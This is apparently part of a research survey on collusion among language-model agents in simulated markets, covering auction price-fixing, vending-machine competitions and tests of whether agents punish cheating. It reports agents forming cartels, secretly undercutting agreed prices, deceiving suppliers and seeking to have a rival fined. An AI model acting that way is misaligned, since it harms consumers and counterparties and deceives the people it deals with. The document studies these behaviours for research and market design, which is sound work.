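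The scorer also appears to have made mistakes. It reported that a DeepSeek V3 agent agreed on prices "with another seller", but in the quoted message the agent asks the recipient to set a bid, which only a buyer can do. It classified a Grok 3 agent as a buyer but quoted it as promising to ask $70, which only a seller can do. The same words appear under Qwen 3's name in the same game, so o3 may have attributed Qwen 3's message to Grok 3. Mazur chose to publish these examples, and the rest may contain more such errors.

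The model that did the scoring also competed, and its agents came fifth out of 13. That ranking gives no obvious sign that it favoured them, but only human ratings could rule that out. Differences between models ranked next to each other are also hard to interpret because the results don't include the number of games per model. With 50 games each, a figure of 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 points in either direction.

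### One agreement, move by move

The GPT-4o seller quoted at the start of this report told its rival to ask $71, so that its own ask of $70 would win, and promised the rival the next round. Mazur doesn't report the costs or bids in that round, so we'll make some up to see what the deal could be worth. Suppose both sellers have a cost of $50, one buyer bids $90, and nobody else bids above $70. Then only one of the two sellers can trade.

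| | GPT-4o seller asks | Rival asks | Trade price | GPT-4o seller's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This round, as agreed | $70 | $71 | $80.00 | $30.00 | $0 |
| Next round, as agreed | $71 | $70 | $80.00 | $0 | $30.00 |
| This round, rival cheats | $70 | $69 | $79.50 | $0 | $29.50 |
| Next round, GPT-4o seller cheats | $69 | $70 | $79.50 | $29.50 | $0 |

The seller whose turn it is to lose can take almost the whole profit by asking $2 less than it promised. The midpoint rule makes this especially cheap, because the $2 cut lowers the price by only $1. The seller whose turn it is to win has little to gain by cheating in that round, but is tempted in the next, when it is its turn to lose.

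The agreement therefore puts most of the risk on the rival, which must give up a sale now in return for a promise. If the GPT-4o seller takes its turn and then cheats, it earns $59.50 over the two rounds and the rival earns nothing. Other proposers also gave themselves the first turn. An o4-mini seller announced that it would ask $79, requested asks of at least $80 from the others "so I get matched", and promised to rotate in the next round. A Grok 4 seller, S1, planned to ask $90 while S2 and S3 asked at least $91, and proposed that S3 take the next turn and S2 the one after.

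Eight rounds don't divide evenly among three sellers, so if the Grok 4 plan began in the first round, S1 and S3 would each get three turns and S2 only two. Even with two sellers, the one due to lose the last round should cheat if it knows the game is ending. How patient the sellers would have to be in a longer game depends on the auction format, which the next section covers.

The temptation to undercut is much smaller when both sellers can trade. Suppose a second buyer bids $80. The rival asking $71 then sells too, at $75.50, and earns $25.50. It could earn $4 more by undercutting the GPT-4o seller and taking the $90 buyer, but it makes a sale either way. "Winning" in this market can therefore mean getting the best buyer instead of being the only seller to trade.

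At least one of the five rotation examples seems to be of this milder kind. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were sellers in the same game, and each proposed asks for all three sellers. Grok 4's list put S1 lowest and Gemini's put S2 lowest, so the advantage would have moved between sellers. But Gemini also promised "three high-priced trades", one for each seller. This is closer to a price floor with a rotating bonus than to classic bid rotation, in which the losers get nothing.

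According to o3, the Grok 4 agent that planned the three-way rotation also told a seller to sit out when it couldn't make a profit. That resembles bid suppression, but a seller whose cost is above the likely price forgoes no profit by staying out, so the instruction may only have been sensible advice.

### Sellers who could message only buyers

Mazur also ran a version in which agents could not message others in the same role. Sellers could no longer agree on a price floor with each other, but some made deals with buyers. A DeepSeek R1 seller told a buyer to bid $50 while it asked $14, for a trade at $32. A Claude Opus 4 seller asked $40 against an agreed bid of $64, for a trade at $52, and o3 found that the seller confirmed the arrangement six times.

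These quotes take advantage of the matching rule. A very high bid and a very low ask both go to the front of the queue, so the two partners are likely to be paired, and because the price is set at the midpoint, they still trade at the price they want. If both quoted $32, they could lose their places to a higher bid or a lower ask.

Each partner has to trust the other, because either could gain by breaking the deal. If the buyer in the DeepSeek R1 deal bids $20 instead of $50 and still gets the match, it pays only $17. If the seller raises its ask to $40 and still gets the match, it receives $45. The cheated partner would notice at once from the price of its own trade, whereas a seller in a price-fixing ring has to work out which of its rivals undercut it.

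It isn't clear that such a deal deserves the same name as a cartel among sellers. Buyers and sellers agree on prices all the time, and this buyer may pay less than it otherwise would. The deal hurts the traders shut out of the match, and perhaps the exchange, whose sealed bids no longer work as intended. o3 still gave all four published examples 9 or 10 out of 10. It scored some buyer-seller deals in the main version just as harshly, so the percentages in the table combine two different kinds of conduct.

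The variant shows that closing one channel may not stop agents from coordinating with whoever they can still reach. However, the published evidence is four selected games, and Mazur gives no rates to compare with the main version's.

### From proposed turns to actual turns

A rotation needs a proposal, an acceptance and then bids that follow the plan. The quotations clearly show that sellers proposed rotations, but it is less certain that other sellers accepted. For the GPT-4o deal, Mazur quotes only the GPT-4o seller, and the claim that the two "formed" a pact is o3's interpretation of the log. The game with Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is better evidence of a shared plan, since two sellers were each organising the others' asks.

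Readers can't check from Mazur's post whether any seller got the turn it was promised. He identifies each quoted game by number, but his results don't show who traded in each round or at what price. The closest evidence is the agents' own claims of success. A Claude Sonnet 4 seller told the others that they had raised the price from $66 to $83, and a Claude Opus 4 seller celebrated four trades at $70 or more. Neither message mentions taking turns, and even if both claims are accurate, prices can also rise because buyers increase their bids.

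A complete log would make it simple to test whether sellers kept an agreement to take turns. Suppose two sellers agree in round one to alternate, and only one of them can trade in each round. If chance decided the later winners, all seven remaining rounds would follow the agreed order in only 1 of 128 games on average, so even a single game could provide good evidence. An analyst would also need to know the sellers' costs, because a seller with a lower cost may win repeatedly without any agreement.

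Testing whether chat affected prices would require a different comparison, in which the same models play with the same costs and values but without a chat channel, as the sellers in the larger double auction did. Mazur's earlier benchmark can't serve as this control because it had eight agents and 30 rounds.

All 13 models proposed a cartel at least once. But Mazur acknowledges that the market is fundamentally a game, with some unrealistic rules. Nothing in the prompt forbade deals, and a model might have treated the chat as a legitimate part of play. The scoring is based on real-world competition law, which the models may not have thought applied to them.

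### Newer models in vending-machine competitions

Broken promises are easier to see in the Vending-Bench Arena competitions run by Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents manage businesses. Several models run rival vending machines at the same location for a simulated year and can email each other. Their agreements concern prices and products instead of turns.

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 played six games. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for a drink that cost $1.50. Once the others had agreed, it charged $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin to become the cheapest seller. Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and it matched the lower price the next day. GPT-5.6 Sol then complained to the simulated management and asked for its rival to be fined or disqualified.

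Over the six games, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), which takes the counts from Andon Labs' post. These counts don't show which model was least reliable, because a model that joins more agreements has more to break. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in every game. It also proposed dividing the products among the machines, much like the division the two firms in the quantity-setting market reached without any messages. It recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later moved towards similar schemes.

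Breaking the most agreements doesn't seem to have earned a model more money. TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, reports final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Claude Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. TechRepublic and Vending Times, in *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), present $11,182 as Claude Opus 5's result in the competition, but the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lists this as its average when it ran a machine alone.

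The goal the agents were given may explain some of the cheating. Mazur's agents had to maximise their own profit, whereas the vending agents, according to TechRepublic, had to make more money than the other models. An agreement that raises everyone's profit equally doesn't help an agent come first, but breaking it does.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than earlier Claude models. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, also from Andon Labs, reported that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion in a later contest with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also formed cartels in nine of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

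In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported four games in which Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude, although all three deceived their suppliers. The contrast with July is unlikely to be due to chance. If six of the ten games contained cartels and the timing were random, the probability that all six would fall in July is 1 in 210. But all three contestants had changed since July, so the improvement can't be credited to any one of them. Four games are also too few to rule out a fairly high rate of collusion. If these models colluded in 40% of games, there would still be about a 13% chance of seeing no collusion in four.

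## How the auction format changes the result

In Lech Mazur's sealed-bid market, the seller whose turn it was to lose could take almost the whole profit by asking $2 less than it had promised. How much a bidder gains by breaking such an agreement depends on what the winner of the auction pays. According to auction theory, bidders can take turns far more easily in a second-price auction than in a first-price one. Simulations with Q-learning programs suggest the opposite, and there is very little direct evidence about language-model agents.

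### Taking turns under two payment rules

Suppose two bidders, A and B, each value every item at $10 and agree to take turns, starting with A.

Suppose it is A's turn to win a second-price auction for an item worth $10. A bids $10 and B bids $0, so A wins, pays B's bid of $0 and makes a profit of $10. B could win only by outbidding A, and it would then pay $10 for an item worth $10. A's high bid protects its turn and costs it nothing, because the winner doesn't pay its own bid. Neither bidder gains by changing its bid, so this is a Nash equilibrium of a single auction, and the deal can hold even if neither bidder cares about the future.

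In a first-price auction, that protection would cost A its entire profit. A has to bid low, say one cent, so B can cheat by bidding two cents and earn about $10 at once. Suppose that both bidders bid $10 for good after any cheating. Then, as in the auction between GPT-4 agents, B waits for its next turn only if its discount factor is at least 0.62. B's later turns are worth $9.38 today at a discount factor of 0.6 and $11.26 at 0.65.

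A can't lower this threshold by bidding more. If the chosen winner always bids $4, B earns only $6 by cheating, but also only $6 from each of its own turns.

The bidders could instead both bid close to zero every time and let chance pick the winner, which needs a discount factor of about 0.5 in either format. For the 19 bids allowed in its simulations, the formulas in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* give thresholds of 0.49 in the first-price auction and 0.51 in the second-price auction. With the same bids, the thresholds for rotation are 0.63 in the first-price auction and 0.03 in the second-price auction. The format therefore greatly changes the threshold for taking turns but barely changes the one for bidding low together.

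*Collusion and the Choice of Auction* (Marc Robinson, 1985) shows that a member of a bidding ring can gain by cheating in a first-price or Dutch auction, but not in a second-price or ascending one.

The second-price deal has a weakness, however, because B loses nothing by bidding $9.99, which would leave A with a profit of one cent. An agent told to earn more than its rival would have good reason to do this. B could also spoil the deal unintentionally, because bidding its full value is safe in a second-price auction and would win the item if A made a mistake. If B cares even slightly about its own next turn, it has a reason to bid zero, but it has to realise that its losing bid sets the price A pays.

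Banchio and Skrzypacz simulated hybrid auctions that fall between the two formats, in which the winner pays a weighted average of the two bids. If the weights are equal, the chosen winner bids $5 and the other bidder bids $0, the winner pays $2.50 and earns $7.50. If the other bidder cheats by bidding just over $5, it pays about $5 and earns about $5. The chosen winner can also cheat, by bidding one cent and saving almost $2.50. If everyone sees both bids, a discount factor of 0.5 is enough to deter both bidders from cheating. Rotation thus requires more patience as the winner's own bid counts for more of the price.

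Mazur's market resembles a first-price auction in this respect, even though the price is halfway between the buyer's bid and the seller's ask. In the invented example with a $90 buyer, a seller earns $30 on its own turn and $29.50 by cheating on the other seller's turn. If both sellers would earn nothing after rotation broke down, sustaining it in a game without a known end would require a discount factor of at least about 0.61.

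### More bidders

If n bidders all bid close to zero, each wins one auction in n on average, but a bidder who cheats still takes the whole $10. The threshold is therefore 1 − 1/n.

In a first-price rotation, the bidder that has just won is the most tempted to cheat because it has the longest wait until its next turn. With three bidders, that turn comes two auctions after the first one in which it must stand aside. It waits if 10 × δ²/(1 − δ³) is at least 10, which requires a discount factor δ of at least about 0.75. With n bidders, the condition is δⁿ⁻¹ + δⁿ ≥ 1.

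| Bidders | Equal low bids, either format | Rotation, first-price | Rotation, second-price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0 |

The second-price threshold stays at zero because one bid of $10 deters all the other members at once. But the ring has to include every bidder, because a single outsider that values the item at $10 and bids that much raises the price to $10, which removes all the profit.

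The other thresholds rise with the number of bidders, but they aren't very demanding. A discount factor of 0.9 means that a bidder would give up 10% of its profit to receive the money one auction sooner. If auctions run every minute, almost any business is more patient than that. Impatience is therefore often the wrong explanation when low bids disappear in a simulation with three or four bidders. More bidders also make it harder to reach a deal, which these thresholds don't measure.

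### What the bidders can see

Bidders can punish only the cheating they can detect. Banchio and Skrzypacz point out that the simplest deal with equal low bids requires each bidder to see the other's bid, while rotation requires only the winner's identity. A seller that announces the winner but hides the bids would therefore make the equal-bid deal harder to enforce without disrupting rotation.

Marshall and Marx (2009), in *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion*, show that such details can matter as much as the choice of format. They study rings in a single second-price or ascending auction, where members can't repay each other by letting each other win later auctions. The winning member often pays the others afterwards, so they need to know that it has won.

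One example is a US government timber sale in March 1985. Three companies agreed that one of them, Astoria Plywood, would win and share the logs with the other two. Astoria won but never shared them, and the head of one of the cheated companies became the government's main witness. The auction had released enough information for the other two to see that Astoria had won and owed them their share.

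An auctioneer can remove that certainty through the registration rules. Suppose bidders register under identification numbers, and the auctioneer doesn't reveal which company holds which number. A ring member could then secretly register twice, win under its second number and keep the whole profit. Members who foresee this have to find another arrangement or give up on the ring.

Secrecy can also help a dishonest bidder. In the Russian oil and gas lease auctions that Marshall and Marx describe, at least two bidders had to register before a sale could go ahead. Many of the auctions with exactly two registered bidders ended after a single bid, and many of the companies in them never won a lease. Marshall and Marx suspect that a single real bidder had often registered twice or arranged for an agent to register.

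One recommendation is to limit what bidders learn about who has registered and, in ascending auctions, about who is bidding. If the auctioneer can keep registrations secret but can't hide the current high bidder in an ascending auction, a sealed second-price auction may be safer. Secrecy also makes it easier for a corrupt auctioneer to favour someone, although automated auctions reduce that risk.

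Rules that hide who won work less well against large cartels that meet repeatedly over many matters. They also do little when there are only two bidders, as in Fish and colleagues' auction, because the losing agent knows that the other one won.

### Why Q-learning programs reverse the ranking

In theory, second-price auctions are better for taking turns, but Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learning programs paid the seller 0.95 in second-price auctions and only 0.24 in first-price ones. Both results can be right, because the theory is about which deals patient bidders would keep once they had reached them, while the simulation shows where a particular learning rule ends up.

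The programs had no memory, so they could not take turns or follow a trigger strategy. Banchio and Skrzypacz note that, according to equilibrium theory, such bidders should compete under both rules. Their first-price bids were low because of how they learned to outbid each other by one increment.

The two accounts diverge for the hybrid auctions. Putting more weight on the winner's own bid made low bids more common among the Q-learning programs, but it makes taking turns harder to sustain.

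The effect of the format also depends on the algorithm. The March 2026 version of *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* reports simulations that varied many settings at once, including the format, the number of bidders and the reserve price (the lowest price the seller accepts). In 1,024 Q-learning runs with constant values, the format had a negligible average effect on revenue. This is compatible with the earlier result, because the average includes programs that revise all their estimates after every auction, and revising estimates this way made Banchio and Skrzypacz's programs competitive too. But it shows that the large gap they found depends on the settings.

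First-price auctions earned the seller less when the bidders were contextual bandits, which are learning algorithms that also use information about the current auction. They earned more when the bidders were programs that spread a fixed budget over many auctions. Adding bidders, by contrast, raised revenue in all six experiments, by about 11% of average revenue with Q-learning and constant values and by 29% with one of the contextual bandits. Once budgets limited the bidding, the size of the budget mattered most.

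None of these algorithms closely resembles a language-model agent. An agent with a table of past auctions has the memory that rotation requires, so the theory could apply to it. But it may also bid low in a first-price auction simply to pay less. That reason is absent in a second-price auction, where a winner can't reduce the price it pays by bidding lower.

### Learning algorithms in procurement

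Two sets of simulations with lowest-bid procurement disagree about how easily collusion arises.

In *AI Collusion in Procurement Auctions*, Tai (2026) simulated two Q-learning sellers that could supply a contract at no cost. They chose among seven bids, from 0 to 1 in steps of one-sixth, and the lower bid won. Unlike Banchio and Skrzypacz's programs, these sellers could base each bid on both sellers' previous bids. After 100,000 auctions, the average bid across 100 runs was about 0.6, which Tai compares with a competitive bid of one-sixth.

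That benchmark is a little too strict, because two bids of one-third are also a one-shot equilibrium. If both sellers bid one-third, each earns one-sixth on average, and a seller that undercuts to one-sixth wins for certain but still earns one-sixth. The programs still ended well above one-third, and in 95% of runs the bid was at least 0.5.

With three sellers, the average bid fell to about one-third, which is no longer an equilibrium because undercutting is now profitable. Impatience can't explain the fall, because Tai set the programs' discount factor at 0.95. If cheating brings a permanent return to bids of one-sixth, a deal to bid two-thirds requires a discount factor of only 0.4 with two sellers and 0.63 with three. Three sellers could therefore have sustained the higher price, but the programs didn't reach it.

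Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion and the Minimum Price Markov Game*, found the lowest-bid rule much more robust to collusion. Their sellers had only two options, a fair price and a price 30% higher. Sellers that chose the higher price earned nothing if any other seller chose the fair one. The researchers trained five kinds of learning algorithm for 100 auctions each and repeated every experiment 100 times.

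With two equally strong sellers, four of the five algorithms ended with both sellers charging the higher price only 3% to 16% of the time. Even the 16% rate is not evidence of coordination, because two sellers that each independently chose the higher price 40% of the time would both choose it in 16% of auctions.

The exception was an algorithm called UCB, short for upper confidence bound. It picks the option with the most optimistic estimate, which favors options it has seldom tried. With two UCB sellers, both charged the higher price in 58% of the final auctions. With five equally strong sellers, all five did so in 43%, but when the five differed in strength, the rate fell to 8%.

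A plausible explanation is that identical UCB sellers keep making the same choice if they begin alike, because they follow the same rule without random experiments. The two UCB sellers differed in only 2% of the final auctions. Such sellers almost never learn that undercutting is profitable, because they only compare everyone charging the fair price with everyone charging the higher price, which earns more. This explanation fits a 2024 proof by Douglas and colleagues, cited in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, that bandit algorithms without randomness always converge to collusion in repeated games and that persistent random experiments prevent it.

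The two procurement studies differ in more than their algorithms. Tai's sellers had a thousand times as many auctions to learn from as those of Sadoune and colleagues. They also had more to gain from colluding, since the highest allowed bid was six times the competitive bid. In the game of Sadoune and colleagues, collusion raises profits by only 30%, and with two equal sellers it requires a discount factor of 0.7. Neither study includes a second-price version, so we can't tell how much of either result comes from the auction format.

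The randomness in language models' replies makes agents less likely to act identically every time. But two agents that run on the same model with the same prompt may still make similar choices, so an experiment should also include pairs of different models.

### Language models in repeated Dutch auctions

Tolety (2025), in *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion*, tested several language models in repeated Dutch auctions where the agents couldn't communicate. A platform posted payouts, and each agent decided when to accept one. Waiting for a better payout is profitable only if no rival accepts first, so agents can collude by all waiting.

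Prices were systematically above the competitive level in auctions with few bidders, but returned to it as the number of bidders grew. Tolety also derives a condition under which collusion is worth sustaining and a formula for the threshold, and reports that the results are consistent with the model.

The general theory suggests why more bidders would lower prices. Suppose n agents all plan to accept at the same high payout, with the winner chosen at random. An agent that accepts just before the others gives up a tiny part of the payout but wins for certain instead of one time in n. If the agents would make no profit after collusion broke down, the calculation is the same as for equal low bids, with a threshold of 1 − 1/n. However, adding bidders would also lower prices if the agents simply found it harder to coordinate, so a fall in prices can't confirm that they were weighing future profits.

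Some agents coordinated on an obvious moment to accept, while others used patient strategies that followed the theoretical incentives. *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* concludes that changing a market's structure can reduce collusion more effectively than limiting the models' capabilities.

Tolety says that, to the best of his knowledge, the results are the first evidence of tacit collusion among language-model bidders. Fish and colleagues had already reported low bids from two GPT-4 agents in 2024, so the claim depends on whether those bids count as collusion. The Dutch auctions also show a link between the number of bidders and the price, which the two-bidder experiment couldn't show.

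They don't show the effect of the format, though, and a Dutch auction poses the same basic problem for a cartel as a first-price auction. A member that sees a rival accept early can't respond until the next auction. In an ascending auction, the chosen winner could keep bidding.

### Whether language models respond to the format

The auction format could affect collusion among language-model agents only if it affects how they bid. It does in one-shot auctions, at least for older models.

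*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with human bidders in seven auction settings. Every bidder's goal was to maximise expected profit. The researchers measured the average distance between a bid and the theoretically correct bid, as a percentage of the average correct bid. For human bidders, they estimated this error at about 25% in first-price auctions and 6% in second-price ones.

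GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash also made larger errors in first-price auctions. GPT-5-mini, a newer reasoning model, bid almost exactly the theoretical amount in formats where bidders' values were private. The small Llama-3-8B made large errors in every format, and its ranking of the formats was the reverse of the human ranking.

The agents also responded to rules other than the payment rule. In a simulated marketplace like eBay, they placed 63% of the deciding bids in the last scheduled period when the auction had a fixed end, but 7% when late bids extended the auction.

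*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) compares two auctions that have the same payment rule and differ only in how the agents submit their bids. Three bidders had private values between $0 and $49. In one version, they submitted sealed second-price bids. In the other, the price rose in steps, and each agent chose whether to stay in or leave without knowing whether its rivals had left. In both, an agent does best by going exactly as high as its value.

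| Model | Average deviation from value, sealed bid | Average deviation from value, rising price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

All four models bid too little on average in the sealed version and bid closer to their value when the price rose step by step. Prompts that laid out what the agent would gain or lose in each case roughly halved the errors, but prompts to think about the opponents' beliefs made play worse overall.

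Researchers who look for collusion in repeated second-price auctions could mistake these errors for a cartel. Even in auctions with no past or future rounds, GPT-4o bid an average of $3.30 too little, or about 13% of the average value of $24.50. GPT-5-mini's nearly perfect bids suggest that this is less of a problem with newer models.

Better bidding by newer models doesn't show whether they are more likely to collude. An agent that understands a second-price auction well enough to bid its value would be a strong competitor by default. It might also notice that it loses nothing by standing aside when its rival bids high. But in a one-shot auction where agents can't communicate, it can't expect the rival to stand aside next time in return.

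### An experiment that varies only the format

None of these studies compares auction formats, with all else held equal, among language-model agents that bid against each other repeatedly. Fish and colleagues used a first-price auction, Tolety a Dutch auction, and Agrawal and colleagues a double auction. The studies also differ in other ways, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of the format.

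Researchers could test the effect of the auction format by repeating the two-bidder auction of Fish and colleagues with half the runs randomly assigned to a second-price rule. They would change only the sentence in the prompt that describes the payment, except that they would also have to drop the reminder that lower bids lead to lower payments, because it is false in a second-price auction. Both agents should see both bids after every round, since otherwise the two formats would reveal different information. The researchers should also cap bids slightly below the item's value, as Banchio and Skrzypacz did.

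Each format would also need a control group in which agents face a new rival every round and have no record of earlier rounds. Low bids in this group would be due to thrift or error, so only a further drop in bids among agents that meet repeatedly would be evidence of collusion.

The experimenters could control how much future profits matter by continuing each game after every round with a known probability, which works like a discount factor. Of the deals described above, only second-price rotation can survive among calculating bidders at 40%, while equal low bids and first-price rotation can also survive at 80%. Games would last an average of only 1.7 rounds at 40% and 5 rounds at 80%, so agents would have to play many of them, with notes from earlier games but a new partner each time. Comparing the two probabilities would also test whether the agents weigh future profits at all, which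 the discounting test of Fish and colleagues gives some reason to doubt.

The losing bids and the order of wins would show which kind of collusion had occurred. If the agents take turns winning the second-price auctions, as theory allows, one should bid near $10 and the other near zero, with the roles alternating. If they behave more like the Q-learning programs, first-price bids should be low and nearly equal, and second-price bids should be close to full value. If low first-price bids are just as common among strangers, that would suggest the agents are bidding low to save money rather than to collude.

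The experimenters could then increase the number of bidders to three and later five, and let some groups exchange messages. They could model this part on *Collusion through Communication in Auctions*, a laboratory study of non-binding communication among human bidders in first- and second-price auctions. Messages would probably matter most in the second-price auction, where the bidders first have to agree on who bids high and who bids zero.

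## Does anyone punish an agent that breaks the pattern?

Low bids and orderly turns show that agents have settled into a pattern, but not why they stay in it. In cartel theory, members stay because they expect to be punished for leaving. Without that threat, agents can still produce the same prices or market shares because they misread the market, follow a fixed rule or have stopped experimenting.

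This objection applies to every experiment so far, including the two-product market of Lin and colleagues, who only inferred the threat of retaliation. Buyers may pay the same price whether or not anyone enforces it, but the remedy depends on whether anyone does. If nobody retaliates, one aggressive competitor can undercut the others and keep what it gains.

Tran and Yu (2026) tested for punishment in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* by making agents cheat. Most language-model agents didn't react in a way that would deter cheating, even when their prices looked like a cartel's.

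### Forcing one agent to cheat

Tran and Yu used two markets. The first was the two-seller pricing market from Fish and colleagues, where the competitive price is about $1.47 and the monopoly price about $1.93. In the second, traders who privately know an asset's value place orders for it, and larger orders move the price against them. A cartel of traders would hold back orders, much as a bidding ring holds back bids.

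The test starts by copying a running market, including both agents' histories and notes. In the copy, the program changes one agent's action for a single round, for example by cutting its price 10%. Both versions continue for several rounds, and the researchers compare the other agent's actions in the two versions. Suppose both sellers charge $1.81 and the program cuts one price to $1.63. If the rival charges $1.63 in the next round of the copy but $1.81 in the original, it has matched the full cut, which counts as a response of 1.

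The two versions use the same random numbers for the models' word choices, so any difference should come from the forced cut. As a check, Tran and Yu also copied markets without forcing anything. The two versions then matched in 94–98% of calls when they ran the model themselves, but in only 23–45% of calls to OpenAI's models. OpenAI's service reproduces random choices less reliably, which makes its results noisier but does not bias them towards either answer.

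A rival may lower its price for reasons other than punishment. A seller that cares only about this round's profit would respond to the cut to $1.63 by lowering its own price about 8 cents, because its most profitable price depends on its rival's. Tran and Yu therefore count a response as punishment only when it is significantly larger than that and the agent that first cut its price doesn't gain overall.

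Both conditions are necessary. At $1.81, an agent that cuts its price by 10% earns an extra 18% of a round's competitive profit. If it then returns to $1.81 while its rival matches the old cut for one round, it loses about 44%. But even the short-sighted response of 8 cents cancels the gain, so an agent that cheats and fails to profit may have met only ordinary competition rather than punishment.

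Three further checks guard against misreading the results:

- Placebos are agents that have no reason or no opportunity to collude, such as a lone trader or a seller whose goal covers only the current round. If they behave like the agents under test, concern for future profits can't be the explanation.
- Changing the currency unit multiplies costs, prices and consumers' valuations by ten. A competitive or collusive equilibrium stays at the same point between the competitive and monopoly prices. A seller that always adds 50 cents to its cost would charge $1.50 in the first currency, close to the competitive price, and $10.50 in the second, where the competitive price is $14.73.
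- Known punishers show whether the test can detect punishment. Tran and Yu used language models with instructions to punish, and Q-learning programs, which earlier research had found to punish in this pricing market.

The test detected the agents known to punish in the pricing market. One round after a forced price cut, Q-learning sellers lowered their own prices by 1.3 times the size of that cut, and cheating lost money. The ratio was 1.72 for Qwen3-8B, a small language model, when its prompt included a rule to punish. The Q-learning sellers also cut their prices after a forced price *rise*, by about 1.3 times its size, so they react to any departure from the usual price, not just to undercutting.

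### Prompted agents in pricing and trading

Of the nine language models that set prices from a prompt alone, only GPT-5.2 punished a price cut. It matched a 10% cut in full, with a response of 1.01, compared with 0.37 for a short-sighted seller. A version whose goal covered only the current round responded by 0.45 and almost entirely stopped responding after one round, so GPT-5.2's concern for later profits seems to matter. GPT-5.2 wrote the rule in its notes: "match the cut immediately next round (do not undercut)".

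This is a mild form of punishment, closer to a shop's promise to match any lower price than to a trigger strategy. It didn't reliably produce a cartel. Only two of GPT-5.2's eight sessions settled at cartel-like prices. Another settled above the monopoly price, two settled at low prices, two were still falling after 100 rounds, and in one the sellers charged different prices. Average profit was 14% above the competitive level, but the difference was not statistically significant.

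Tran and Yu then reran the test six times in each of the two cartel-like sessions, and the rival again matched every cut in full. They chose these sessions after seeing the prices in them, so the retest shows that GPT-5.2 can enforce a high price but doesn't measure how often it does.

Most of the other models' high prices depended on the currency. Tran and Yu tested seven set-ups of six open-weight models with their own prompt. In six of the set-ups, changing the currency changed where the price sat between the competitive and monopoly levels. Mistral-7B's average price was 75% of the way from competition to monopoly in the original currency and 9% of the way in the other. Qwen3-32B's fell from 96% to 25%. A researcher who saw only the first set of prices could easily have reported a cartel. Qwen3-32B responded to one type of price cut more than a short-sighted seller would, but so did its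 placebo, which had no incentive to consider the future.

In trading, the most common mistake was to ignore how much trading the market could absorb. When uninformed traders place larger orders, an informed trader can trade more without moving the price much, so its best order is larger. Qwen3-8B's orders barely changed, so the same pair of agents looked far more aggressive than competitors would in a thin market and less aggressive than a cartel would in a deep one.

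Tran and Yu ran 140 tests on language-model traders that were not instructed to punish. Only two responses were significantly above zero, about as many as chance would produce. In 116 of these tests, though, the traders saw only the total of all orders, and under those conditions even a trader instructed to punish hardly responded. The other 24 tests are more informative because the traders saw each other's orders, and none of those responses was significant. But the prompted traders earned no more than competitors would, so they had no successful cartel to protect.

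Q-learning programs in the trading market held back their orders almost as much as a cartel would, yet they never responded to cheating, which gained the cheater 23% of a round's competitive profit. The reason is similar to the one for low bids in first-price auctions. Random price movements sometimes made large orders look bad, and the programs stopped trying them. When Tran and Yu had the programs revise their estimates for every possible order after each round, the programs stopped holding back.

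### What training against different rivals produced

A company might also train its agent by letting it practise against competitors and rewarding it for profit. Tran and Yu did this in the pricing market with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open-weight model, and then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself.

An agent trained against copies of itself learned to charge its cost plus 50 cents. It ignored its rival and kept the same 50-cent markup when the currency changed.

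Another agent trained against tit-for-tat, a program that repeats its opponent's last price. Cutting the price against this program wins customers for one round, but the program matches the cut in the next, so the agent learned to keep its price high. Two copies of the agent both charged twice their cost, slightly above the monopoly price, and earned about 50% more than competing sellers would. But each had learned only to avoid undercutting, not to punish it, so neither responded when the other cheated.

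The last rival charged the monopoly price but cut it by 10–25% in about half the rounds. The agent could stop the cuts for a while only by starting a price war, charging well below both the competitive price and the rival's reduced price. It learned to match the cuts instead. Two copies of this agent also charged twice their cost and earned almost exactly the same profits as the pair from tit-for-tat training, but unlike that pair, they matched a cheat's cut. Their prices hardly ever varied, so no analysis of past prices could have distinguished the two pairs.

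The table compares responses to a forced 10% cut. Each figure for trained agents comes from one training run. The last column is a percentage of one round's competitive profit.

| Seller | Response per dollar of the cut | Short-sighted response | Cheat's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.01 | 0.37 | −49% (± 62) |
| GPT-5.2, current round only | 0.45 | 0.40 | −24% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.42 | 0.40 | −28% |
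| gpt-oss-20b | 0.23 | 0.41 | −20% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against copies | 0.00 | 0.41 | −8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against tit-for-tat | 0.00 | 0.37 | +39% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a cheat | 1.00 | 0.36 | −18% |

Several price cuts that broke the pattern lost money even though rivals didn't punish them, because a seller already near the competitive price has nothing to gain from cutting further.

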